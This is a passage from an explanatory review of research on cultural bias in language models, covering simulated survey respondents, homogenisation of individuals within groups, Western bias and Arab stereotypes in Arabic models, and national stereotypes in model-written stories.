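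According to the audit, the scores of exactly 5 mean that the national average lies at the very end of the answer scale, but this would require every respondent to have chosen the same extreme answer. The scores more likely show a country's position relative to other countries. If so, subtracting them from ratings of advice does not give a meaningful distance, and the overall figure of 0.76 is also unreliable. This problem does not affect the comparison of the countries' order, but the doubt about whether the questions measure individualism still does.

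The ratings of the advice may also reflect stereotypes. The instructions to the two judging models included the user's country, so the judges could have rated the same advice as more collectivist when that country was Japan, because they associated Japan with collectivism. Hiding the country from them would have tested this.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's power-distance result for Japan is separate evidence that models exaggerate Japanese deference. The audit did not compare the advice with earlier surveys, so it does not show whether the exaggeration reflects how Japan used to be.

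Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish past norms from present ones in 26 societies, not just Japan. They asked the models to estimate norms today and 20 years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those measured between two surveys. Much of the models' success came from scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became more acceptable as personal audio devices spread. Without those scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but between −0.09 and 0.01 for the other three models. Models that distinguish periods so poorly could easily describe an earlier Japan as the present one, but they could also repeat a reputation that was never accurate.

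## Are people within a country made too alike?

If a model answered 7 for every American on the World Values Survey's question about God, it would get the country's average nearly right but be wrong about almost everyone in it. This is an extreme case of homogenisation, in which a model pulls the simulated answers of individuals towards the average of their group.

Adding variety alone does not solve the problem. In the earlier two-country example, 70% of people in country A say yes. If a model assigns yes to a random 70% of its simulated people, the total is correct, but each simulated answer has only a 58% chance of matching the real person's (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Assigning yes to everyone would be right for 70% of people but would put the total at 100%. A model given only people's nationality therefore can't produce both the correct total and the best guess about each person. Over ten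 unrelated questions with the same split, the random method would get all ten answers right for only about 0.4% of people.

### Too little variation

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, tested how much simulated people from one country vary. They had GPT-4 play an adult from the United States or South Korea, 1,000 times per condition, and fill in a ten-question personality test. When it played Americans in English and Koreans in Korean, the Koreans scored lower on all five traits, as they do in studies of real people. But the simulated people were much too similar. The standard deviation of the Americans' extraversion scores was 0.99, compared with 2.90 among real Americans, even with the model's output set to be as random as possible. Every simulated American came from the same prompt, which contained no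 personal details.

As with CDP, too little variation can make a gap between countries look exaggerated when it has shrunk, because psychologists often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. On agreeableness, real Americans scored 0.96 points higher than real Koreans, while GPT-4's Americans scored 0.74 points higher than its Koreans. Yet the standardised gap rose from 0.48 to 0.88, because the standard deviations fell from just over 2 points to less than 1.

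The test measured personality, but models' answers about values also lack variation. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that models' answers were much more concentrated than people's when the prompt named a country.

### What a country's name adds

In the European Social Survey experiment, Chuyao Wang of the London School of Economics tested whether adding personal details to the prompt makes simulated people more realistic. The prompts for each of 685 respondents per country ranged from the country alone to 20 details such as age, education, income and political leaning. The figures below are for Qwen 2.5-7B answering as the person, which did better than the other model, Llama 3.1-8B.

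For each question, Wang correlated the simulated national averages with the real ones across the 30 countries. When the description gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, while the full set of 20 details gave 0.44. Information about education, work and income made the averages less accurate.

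To test whether Qwen was responding to the particular country named, Wang gave every respondent a false country name and left the other details unchanged. On the 29 questions without a reversed answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a false one. But the simulated averages with false names matched the falsely named countries hardly any better than the real ones, probably because the other details still gave clues to where people lived. Without the country's name, a text classifier could identify the country from the full description 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. Wang concludes that personal details do not revise the assumption attached to a country's name, but here they seem to have partly counteracted it.

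The country's name also contributed to Qwen's backward rankings on questions with reversed scales. Wang compared prompts with and without the name on 22 questions. When the scales were given only as digits, adding the name generally improved the ranking on ordinary questions but worsened it on reversed ones. When the ends of the scale were described in words, adding the name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed ones.

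Even so, the average of a country's neighbours remained the better predictor. Its median correlation with the real results was 0.55, and its typical error was 5.6% of the scale's length, compared with 18% for Qwen with full profiles. Adding national income per person raised the correlation to 0.62. The advantage over Qwen in ranking countries is modest and might disappear with a better answer format, but the advantage in estimating their averages is large. The method requires survey data from neighbouring countries, which researchers may not have for other parts of the world.

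Qwen's answers contained almost no information about individuals. Wang found a median correlation of 0.028 between the simulated and real answers of people within the same country, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation between them. A simple regression based on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached 0.210, or only about 4% of the variation. The regression had the advantage of using the survey answers, but it shows that the profiles contained information that was not reflected in Qwen's answers. Qwen's simulated people differed from one another, though less than real people do. When Wang ran the same prompts again, 95% of the variation between the simulated people turned out to be random.

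Some of the worst results were on questions closely related to facts in the profile. On how people felt about their household income, the regression scored 0.47 and Qwen scored −0.15, although the profile stated each person's income bracket. The reversed scale is again a likely cause, because low numbers on this question mean living comfortably. Describing the ends of the scale in words raised the median correlation for individuals on the 22 questions only from 0.010 to 0.079.

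Accurate national averages also did not indicate where the model would do well on individuals. Across the 42 questions, Qwen's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But the average correlation for individuals was higher in Israel (0.077) than in Switzerland (0.014).

### Closer to the group than to the person

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that larger models also portray people as closer to a group average. They asked seven models 55 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real respondents. The models answered with no information about the person, with a demographic profile, or after a conversation with a simulated user based on that person.

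Their main measure is the homogenisation rate. For a person u in group g, let h be the person's own answers, m the model's answers for that person, and c the centre of the group, which consists of the median human answer to each question. Then:

Homogenisation rate = share of people for whom d(m, c) < d(h, c)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two sets of answers. The rate is the share of people whom the model places closer to the centre of their group than they really are. Suppose the centre is 5 on each of two questions and a person answers 2 and 8, which is a distance of about 4.2. If the model answers 4 and 6, its distance is about 1.4, so this person counts as homogenised. The human baseline replaces the model's answers with those of another member of the group, which gives a rate of about 50% because either person is equally likely to be closer to the centre.

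In the table, agreement is the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. The conversation figures are averages over two topics, career and investment advice.

| Model | Agreement, no information | Agreement, profile | Agreement, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
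| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |

Profiles improved agreement in five of the seven models, and all five had homogenisation rates above the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the groups themselves mattered by shuffling people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. In the same five models, the real labels produced a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones for all six characteristics. This permutation test shows that the models adjusted their answers to the group, but group membership may not explain the whole rate, because a model that always gave middling answers would also be close to the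 centre of every group.

A high rate does not prove that the model could have done better with the same profile. A statistician who knew only each person's group would minimise squared error by predicting the group average for everyone, which would give a homogenisation rate close to 100%. A low rate also does not mean that a model represents individuals accurately. In the example above, answers of 8 and 2 would reverse the person's own but would not count as homogenised. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate and also the lowest agreement when given a profile. Qwen2.5-7B is clearer evidence of harmful homogenisation, because a profile lowered its agreement while 69% of people ended up closer to the centre of their group.

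The profiles named a continent but no country, and the groups were based on continent, age, education, occupation, social class and immigration status. The 83% figure therefore does not measure how alike the model makes people within a single country, such as Egypt or Japan. Naming the country might reduce homogenisation, for example by separating Serbs from other Europeans, or increase it by invoking a national stereotype.

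Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced homogenisation in all seven models, but restored individuality only partially at best. In four models, including GPT-5.1, answers agreed less with the person's own after a conversation than when the model had no information about the person. These models' answers had moved away from the group's centre but no closer to the person's own answers.

The conversations could not have revealed much about the real respondents, because GPT-5 played the users from their demographic details and had to invent the rest. The instructions also changed with the format, from personalising the response when the model was given a profile to adopting the user's perspective when it was given a conversation. Conversations could also name the country, as when one simulated user mentioned working in Serbia. The effect of length varied between models. In conversations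 about careers, GPT-5.1's rate was above 80% after one and three turns but fell to 24% after five, when Qwen2.5-72B's was still 73%.

Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group centres after these conversations than when given a profile. This result does not depend on simulated users, but the test measured only how far the answers were from the group, not whether they matched the users' own values.

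### Groups as outsiders describe them

When a model gives everyone in a group similar answers, those answers may not come from the group's own view of itself. Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. Their experiment covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, but no nationalities. People answered open questions either as members of a group or while imitating a group they did not belong to. The models answered from the perspective of each group.

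The models' answers were less varied than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers typically fell into only three. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve this, because the text became incoherent before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers.

For some groups, the models also sounded more like outsiders than members. This was especially common for white people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision when the models were asked what life is like for the group in American society. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". Using a name typical of the group instead of a label such as "Black woman" often brought the answers closer to those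 of real members, though less so for white people.

Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. The same could apply to nationality, since people writing for readers in their own country have little reason to state it, but this experiment did not test that.

They attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards models for producing likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model scores best on the usual pre-training objective when it assigns a 30% probability to a view expressed in 30% of the relevant texts. Post-training may narrow the range further, as the researchers suggest for the GPT models.

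### How much a person's country explains

Researchers can also use nationality to predict how well a model's default answers fit a person. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied this at Ghent University with ten models and 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model the survey's value questions 20 times in English, without naming a country, and used its most common answer to each. They then scored how closely each respondent matched each model, averaging over the 45 questions that all ten models answered, with higher scores for closer matches.

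Country explained 7% of the variation in these scores for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model, so most of the variation between individuals was unexplained. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of people barely reduced the differences between countries.

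These percentages are consistent with the smaller shares of variation in people's values that country explains in surveys. The Ghent scores measure closeness to a particular model, and averaging over 45 questions cancels out some of the variation in individual answers. For six of the ten models, country explained much less on 21 questions about personal values and traits, such as following rules or seeking adventure, and less than the personal characteristics did. Country seems to matter more for opinions on topics such as gender equality and climate change than for abstract values.

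A model can do fairly well on this measure just by staying near the middle of the scale, as it can with distances from Hofstede's scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest average scores (0.75 and 0.71), both tended to stay near the middle.

### When correct totals are enough

Errors about individuals don't matter if they cancel out and only the group total is needed, as when a government wants to know what share of the population supports a policy. People who use simulated surveys may defend them on these grounds, and the defence is good if researchers have checked the model against real answers to similar questions. Without that check, a model's success on one topic is weak evidence of success on another, as the large differences between questions in Chuyao Wang's experiment show.

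Simulating individuals may be unnecessary if only group-level results matter. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with direct requests for group averages in four European countries. For the models Mistral and Terra, direct requests gave better estimates of the loneliness gap between older and younger adults in every country. For DeepSeek, simulation estimated the gap better, but direct requests gave more accurate group averages.

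Researchers who want to know how opinions are related need more than correct totals for each question. Suppose half of a population accepts both abortion and divorce, and the other half rejects both. A simulation that draws the two answers independently gets both totals right, but half of its simulated people accept one and reject the other, which no one in the real population does.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured this kind of error using 100 World Values Survey questions and respondents from the United States. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulation represents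 the population about as well as another sample of real people would, and higher values mean it leaves some people without a close match.

Six models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing every answer independently from the real percentages gave 1.16, so the models did worse than a method that ignores all connections between a person's answers. A statistical method that also reproduced the links between pairs of questions reached 1.04. Both methods had the advantage of using data from the people they were meant to represent. Even when Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real totals, the ratios fell only to between 1.13 and 1.15, so wrong totals were only part of the problem.

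The reply also fails when a chatbot advises one person, because errors about other people cannot cancel out the error about that user.

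## Western bias and Arab stereotypes in Arabic-language models

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested language models in Arabic for stereotyped portrayals of Arabs and for Western suggestions in Arab contexts, two errors that surveys of values miss. The title refers to models that suggested alcoholic drinks even after Arabic prompts that mentioned Islamic prayer. To measure how common these errors are, the researchers built a data set called CAMeL and used it in four tests of 16 models.

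### What CAMeL contains

CAMeL has two parts. The first is a list of 20,368 items in Arabic, each labelled Arab or Western. The items fall into eight types: people's names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. The researchers took many of them from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They found others by searching Arabic web pages for phrases that usually come before an item of a given type, such as "sister named" before a person's name. Two native speakers then sorted the results and agreed closely. The list has 12,497 cities but only 142 drinks and 119 items of clothing.

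The second part is a set of 628 prompts made from posts on Twitter (now X), each with the original item replaced by a blank. In 250 of them, the context is Arab, as in a post about the writer's Arab cooking with the name of the dish left out. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about a dish that tasted terrible. About two-thirds of the prompts with an Arab context are in dialect, and the rest are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

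Some of the 16 models, such as AraBERT, were trained only on Arabic text. Others were trained on Arabic and English, like JAIS, or on many languages, like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many are small models that can fill in a blank or label a sentence but cannot hold a conversation, so not every test was run on every model.

### Poor Arabs and likeable Westerners

In the first test, the researchers took each Arab and Western name in CAMeL and asked models, in Arabic, to write a story about a character with that name. They then compared the adjectives in the two groups of stories using an odds ratio. An adjective's odds are the number of times it appears in a group divided by the number of times all other adjectives appear. If "poor" accounted for 10 of 1,000 adjectives in the stories about characters with Western names and 40 of 1,000 in the stories about characters with Arab names, its odds ratio would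 be (10/990) ÷ (40/960), or about 0.24. A ratio below 1 means the adjective is more typical of stories about characters with Arab names.

The researchers looked for stereotypes among the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest. Words for poverty and traditionalism were more typical of Arab characters, and "poor" appeared persistently across models. Arab men were also more often portrayed as dominant, and Arab women as benevolent. Western characters were more often portrayed as likeable or of high status, and Western men as wealthy. Many of the stories the researchers read began with an Arab character's birth into a "poor and modest family".

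This is an evaluative stereotype, and it is unlikely to be due to chance because it recurs in different models. It has some basis, since average incomes are lower in most Arab countries than in Western Europe and North America. But some Arab countries, such as Qatar, are very rich, and a first name gives little information about a person's income. The odds ratios used in the test do not show how many stories contained the stereotype, because an adjective can be four times as common in one group and still be rare in both. A Western name in an Arabic story may also suggest a foreign setting, so some of the difference may come from the setting rather than the character.

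### Recognising names and judging sentiment

For the second and third tests, the researchers filled each blank in the prompts with 50 random Arab items and then with 50 random Western ones, so the two sets of sentences differed only in the items.

The second test measured how well models find the names of people and places in a sentence. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall (the share of actual names that the model found):

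F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a text contains 100 place names and a model marks 80, of which 60 are correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. Most models did better on Western names, by around 5 points for people and up to 20 points for places, even though the sentences were about Arab life.

A follow-up paper, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), suggests that much of this gap comes from the Arabic language rather than from a preference for the West. Naous and Xu expanded CAMeL to 58,086 items, added English versions, and asked Llama 3.3 70B and other models to pick out the item mentioned in a longer text. In Arabic, Llama found 96% of Western places but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, it found almost all of both.

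One reason is that many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish name "makloube", for instance, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" means only the dish. Naous and Xu tested the 100 place names that appeared most often in web text for each Arab country. The largest models were right about 70% of the time when the name had another meaning and nearly 90% when it did not. The gap is still unfair to Arabic speakers, because software that relies on these models will work less well for them, but it is weak evidence of prejudice against Arabs in the models.

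The third test comes closer to measuring an opinion. Models had to label about 12,000 sentences in each set as positive, negative or neutral. Nearly all of them wrongly labelled more sentences as negative when the sentences contained an Arab item. There was no clear pattern in the sentences wrongly labelled as positive. The effect was probably small, since F1 scores on the two sets hardly differed. The models had also learned the task from hotel reviews, which are quite different from social media posts.

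### The Cultural Bias Score

The fourth test used the probabilities that a model assigns to different ways of filling a blank. For each prompt, the researchers paired every Arab item with every Western item of the same type and calculated a Cultural Bias Score (CBS):

CBS = pairs in which the Western item is more probable ÷ all pairs

Suppose the blank needs a drink, and a model gives Arabic coffee a probability of 4%, mint tea 1% and sahlab (a hot milk drink) 0.2%. It gives whisky 2% and cider 0.1%. Pairing each Arab drink with each Western one makes six pairs. Whisky is more probable than mint tea and sahlab, and cider is less probable than all three Arab drinks, so the Western drink is more probable in two of the six pairs and the CBS is 33%. The researchers averaged such scores over all the prompts for each type of item.

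The CBS does not measure how often a model would write something Western. If the probability of Arabic coffee in the example rose to 40%, the CBS would still be 33%, but a model choosing among the five drinks would pick whisky or cider only about 5% of the time.

When the context is Arab, only Arab items fit, so an ideal model would score close to 0%. The actual averages ranged from about 45% to 65%. The table shows seven of the models. GPT-4 has no score because OpenAI does not provide the necessary probabilities.

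| Model | Training languages | Arab context | Neutral context | Lowest type (Arab context) | Highest type (Arab context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large) | Arabic | 46% | 46% | Men's clothing, 31% | Places of worship, 63% |
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46% | 48% | Male names, 32% | Places of worship, 65% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57% | 60% | Women's clothing, 48% | Male names, 76% |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51% | 52% | Male names, 41% | Women's clothing, 62% |
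| XLM-R (large) | Many | 54% | 56% | Female names, 39% | Places of worship, 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | Many | 62% | 61% | Authors, 44% | Female names, 69% |
| BLOOM | Many | 63% | 62% | Drinks, 57% | Places of worship, 76% |

Naous and colleagues interpret these scores as a noticeable preference for Western items. That is accurate for GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, but a model that could not distinguish Arab items from Western ones would score about 50%. Many of the models scored close to that, and eight of the 22 versions tested scored below it. The models' main fault seems to be that they ignored the context. Their average scores on prompts with an Arab context differed from those on neutral prompts by at most about three points. The comparison is not exact because the two sets contain different sentences, but a model that took the Arab context into account should have scored much lower with it than without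 it.

Models trained only on Arabic still showed Western bias, scoring between 46% and 57%. The researchers suspect this is because much Arabic text is about Western topics. Multilingual models did somewhat worse overall, scoring between 49% and 63%, though the two ranges overlap considerably.

The differences between types of item are harder to interpret. Models often split a word or name into several pieces, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of the pieces. A long name may therefore score higher if its later pieces are easy to predict from the first. The high scores for places of worship, for example, may partly reflect how churches and mosques are named in Arabic.

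### Adding a label or examples to the prompt

The researchers tried two ways of steering models towards Arab culture. Starting the prompt with the label "[Arab]" had little effect, but starting it with several random Arab items of the right type lowered the CBS of most models.

The label added almost no information to most of the CAMeL prompts with an Arab context, because they already contained the word "Arab" or something equally clear. Many of the models had also never learned to follow instructions. These two facts may explain why the label failed when naming a country improved a model's answers in the survey experiments. The success of the examples doesn't show that the models understood the prompts, because a model that has just read the names of several Arab dishes can continue the list without understanding any of the sentence that follows.

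A change of grammar had a smaller effect. Arabic speakers often leave out the pronoun "I" because the verb form shows who is speaking. When the researchers removed the pronoun from neutral prompts to make them sound less like English, the score fell by 3.9 points for BLOOM and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. It fell by less than half a point in most of the other multilingual models and rose by 2.6 points in mT5.

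Switching to English made more difference. Naous and Xu found that models adapted to an Arab context better in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases. Some scores for names and places fell to between 15% and 30%, though food and drink remained difficult in both languages. A model can therefore contain relevant knowledge but fail to use it in Arabic, the language in which Arab users are most likely to need it.

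### Two regions instead of 22 countries

CAMeL cannot show whether a model understands any particular Arab country. If a model suggested a Moroccan dish to an Egyptian, the test would count the answer as correct. The label "Western" is just as broad, since it covers Western Europe and North America.

Treating the Arab world as one unit hides large differences in the customs that CAMeL's title refers to. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions of appropriate behaviour in all 22 Arab League countries. According to these descriptions, alcohol is strictly prohibited in Saudi Arabia and Libya, acceptable in certain venues in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, and comparatively accepted in Lebanon. They also include advice against couples holding hands in public in Egypt and Syria, but not in Lebanon or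 Tunisian cities.

These data have a similar weakness at a smaller scale, because they usually give one norm for a whole country. They come partly from travel blogs and embassy travel advice, which tend to describe what is safe for a foreigner to do rather than how much locals disagree. Native speakers checked the test questions and rejected about 15% of the original English descriptions, but their approval does not show how many people follow a norm.

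CAMeL also equates region with religion by counting mosques as Arab and churches as Western. Millions of Arabs are Christians, so a church is an ordinary answer for some people in Cairo or Beirut. Some of the prompts reduce this problem by referring to Muslim practices, such as night prayers during Ramadan, but the labels do not account for Arab Christians.

### How far items bear on values

*Having Beer after Prayer?* is often cited alongside research on values, but it contains no questions about values. The review *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) criticises one study of Western favouritism in English and Arabic for giving examples of cultural bias without defining it concretely. CAMeL's results are similarly open to misreading. A model may prefer lasagne to makloube only because the word appears more often in its training data, and a person who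 eats lasagne can hold any view on religion, authority or the family.

Alcohol and clothing are more closely tied to values than football clubs and cities are, because many communities have religious and moral rules about what people drink and wear. A model that suggests wine after prayers, for example, fails to reflect something that matters to many Muslims. The average CBS weights all item types equally, so a high score may have little to do with values. The stories are more relevant because "traditional" describes a person's outlook, but even they show how a model portrays people rather than which beliefs it attributes to them.

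Evidence about the values models express in Arabic has to come from surveys. The survey experiment by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a Western lean in Arabic, as CAMeL did, but neither result implies the other. AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, did poorly on both kinds of test. In CAMeL, it scored 85% on authors and 78% on football clubs. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a smaller version of AceGPT did not move towards Arab values on a survey. That survey had only ten questions and was in English, so it is weak evidence about the model's answers in Arabic.

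### The same tests in Asian languages

If models favoured the West in general, they should also do so in other non-Western languages. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Camellia* with nine Asian languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. They collected 19,530 items and 2,173 prompts, and tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

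In contexts where only a local item fitted, the CBS was mostly between 30% and 40%. This is far from the ideal but below 50%, so the models usually gave the local item a higher probability than the Western one. Scores in neutral contexts were only slightly higher. The failure to respond to context therefore recurred in Asia, but the overall preference for Western items did not. The scores are not strictly comparable with those for Arabic, because the models were newer and the researchers multiplied the probabilities of a word's pieces instead of averaging them, which tends to favour short words.

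The developer's region seemed to matter for some languages. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suggest it had more relevant training data, though none of the developers disclose theirs.

The other two tests give clearer evidence against a general Western bias. Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western items with negative sentiment, while Qwen often associated Asian items with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. The models were also often better at finding local items in a paragraph than Western ones, although Llama and Qwen were better at finding Western items in Vietnamese and Urdu. The disadvantages that Naous and colleagues found for Arab items may therefore be specific to Arabic, or to the older models they tested.

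### What newer models know about Arab culture

The largest recent models do very well at recognising the culturally appropriate answer in Arabic multiple-choice tests. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, had native speakers from 13 countries prepare 3,471 short dialogues, each with three possible replies, only one of which fitted the local culture. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 94% to 95% of cases, both in Modern Standard Arabic and in dialect. GPT-5 was less accurate on dialogues about customs specific to one country (91% in Modern Standard Arabic) than on the rest (97%).

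Small models designed for Arabic did much worse, with scores between 34% and 78%, in some cases partly because they failed to identify which country the dialogue was about. Fanar, a model with nine billion parameters, improved from 39% to 62% in Modern Standard Arabic when the prompt named the region and country.

More recent models get similar results. *Jais 3* (2026) reports scores of 84% to 99% on several tests of Arab culture for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 for the cultural appropriateness of their Arabic answers, compared with 3.1 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. However, another language model gave these ratings, and it may share the blind spots of the models it rated.

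Lack of knowledge is therefore no longer a good explanation for the best models' errors about Arab culture. But multiple-choice questions make it clear that culture matters, and they include the right answer among the options. CAMeL's neutral prompts measure a model's preferences when nothing in the prompt points to culture. A model could do well on multiple-choice tests and still write about Western food and names by default.

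### Whether the stereotypes persist

Newer evidence on stereotypes of Arabs depends heavily on the task given to the models. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other models write debates in seven languages, including Arabic. Each prompt described a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, who might defend revenge or oppose peace efforts. The model had to assign each role to Westerners, Arabs, Africans, Indians or South Asians. In debates on terrorism and religion, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role at least 89% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

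The association between Arabs and terrorism is strong, but the prompt required the model to produce a stereotype and let it choose only whom the stereotype was about. A model that ranked Arabs first by a small margin every time would get the same score as one with a much stronger prejudice. The result does not show how often models would make this association in ordinary conversation.

When a task does not ask for stereotypes, the effects can be tiny. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, 39 yes-or-no questions about people described in short English biographies that differed only in the person's first name. On average, the models called the person warm 2.4 percentage points less often when the name was Arab than when it was white-sounding, and lazy 0.5 points more often. The warmth difference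 went in this direction in 16 of the 19 models and the laziness difference in 15, so the differences are probably not just noise.

The largest of these effects favoured Arabs. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable, by an average of 7.6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for discrimination in hiring, which is easy to test and attracts public attention, while leaving less obvious associations in place. The names came from American voter records and the texts were in English, so the experiment does not show whether current models writing stories in Arabic would still begin with a poor and modest family.

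## National stereotypes in stories written by models

A model can reject a national stereotype when asked about it directly and still use it in a story. Developers train models to respond carefully to questions that look like tests of prejudice, as questions about nationality do. A request for a short story about a doctor and a patient doesn't look like a test, but the story requires choices about who is rich, who needs help and where each character comes from. Evaluative stereotypes, such as the portrayal of Arab characters as poor in the CAMeL stories, appear in these choices.

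*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard question-answering test of social bias. Yet all 23 models in the paper's experiment, including Claude Opus 4.6, wrote stories with associations that the models themselves rated as harmful. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) reports a similar gap in a political questionnaire. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers hardly changed when an English prompt told it to act as a French speaker, but they moved towards the authoritarian right when the questions were in French. This is weaker evidence, because translation can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

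Invented characters also have official uses. In a pilot that the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2024, immigration officers practised interviewing AI-generated refugees (cited in Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*).

### Matching nations to adjectives

*Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2024) reports an early experiment with a task halfway between a questionnaire and a story. Four models, including GPT-4o, played a person of each of 193 nationalities and named the nation that came to mind on hearing a description such as "peaceful" or "filthy". The experiment balanced positive and negative descriptions, so if a model viewed a region neutrally, about half of the region's mentions should come from positive ones. The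 table gives the range across the four models.

| Region | Share of all answers | Mentions that came from positive descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 39–52% | 53–63% |
| Asia-Pacific | 13–22% | 46–63% |
| Eastern Europe | 9–11% | 30–44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7–10% | 39–53% |
| Africa | 7–9% | 36–53% |

The four models in Kamruzzaman and Kim's study mentioned Western countries most, but two were slightly more positive about the Asia-Pacific region. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that all the models favoured the West. The low rating of Eastern Europe is the more consistent result. Giving a model a nationality mainly made it mention that country and its neighbours more often. Some rivalries also appeared, with Russian personas most negative about Ukraine and Indian personas most negative about Pakistan.

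Direct questions produced much more flattering answers than the adjective task. When asked directly, Canadian personas gave a favourable opinion of the United States 99.9% of the time, compared with 57% of real Canadians in a Pew survey. In the adjective task, only 32% of their mentions of the United States came from positive descriptions. Across ten nationalities, the adjective task was closer to the survey results on average, but it was further from them than direct questions were when American personas rated other countries. Only 8% of the American personas' mentions of the United Kingdom were positive, although 86% of real Americans view it favourably. The choice of adjectives may partly explain this, since they came from a tool built mostly on old books and included phrases such as "perfidious and perverse".

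The four models are now old, though Chuyao Wang still cited the result in 2026 as evidence that models rate nations systematically. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested a related but different question by having models judge between pairs of countries. Four models in this study favoured China over the United Kingdom in 84% to 100% of cases when prompted in French to be a Chinese patriot. A strongly worded persona can therefore determine which country a model prefers.

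### Foreigners in stories about Americans

Nguyen and colleagues looked for stereotypes in 500,000 stories of up to 100 words that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 had written for an earlier experiment. The prompts covered 50 situations at school, at work and in personal relationships, each in two versions. In the neutral version of one situation, an American doctor works an overtime shift, while in the unequal version the doctor treats a patient in need. The researchers trained another model to find foreign nationalities in the stories and identify which character, if any, each one described.

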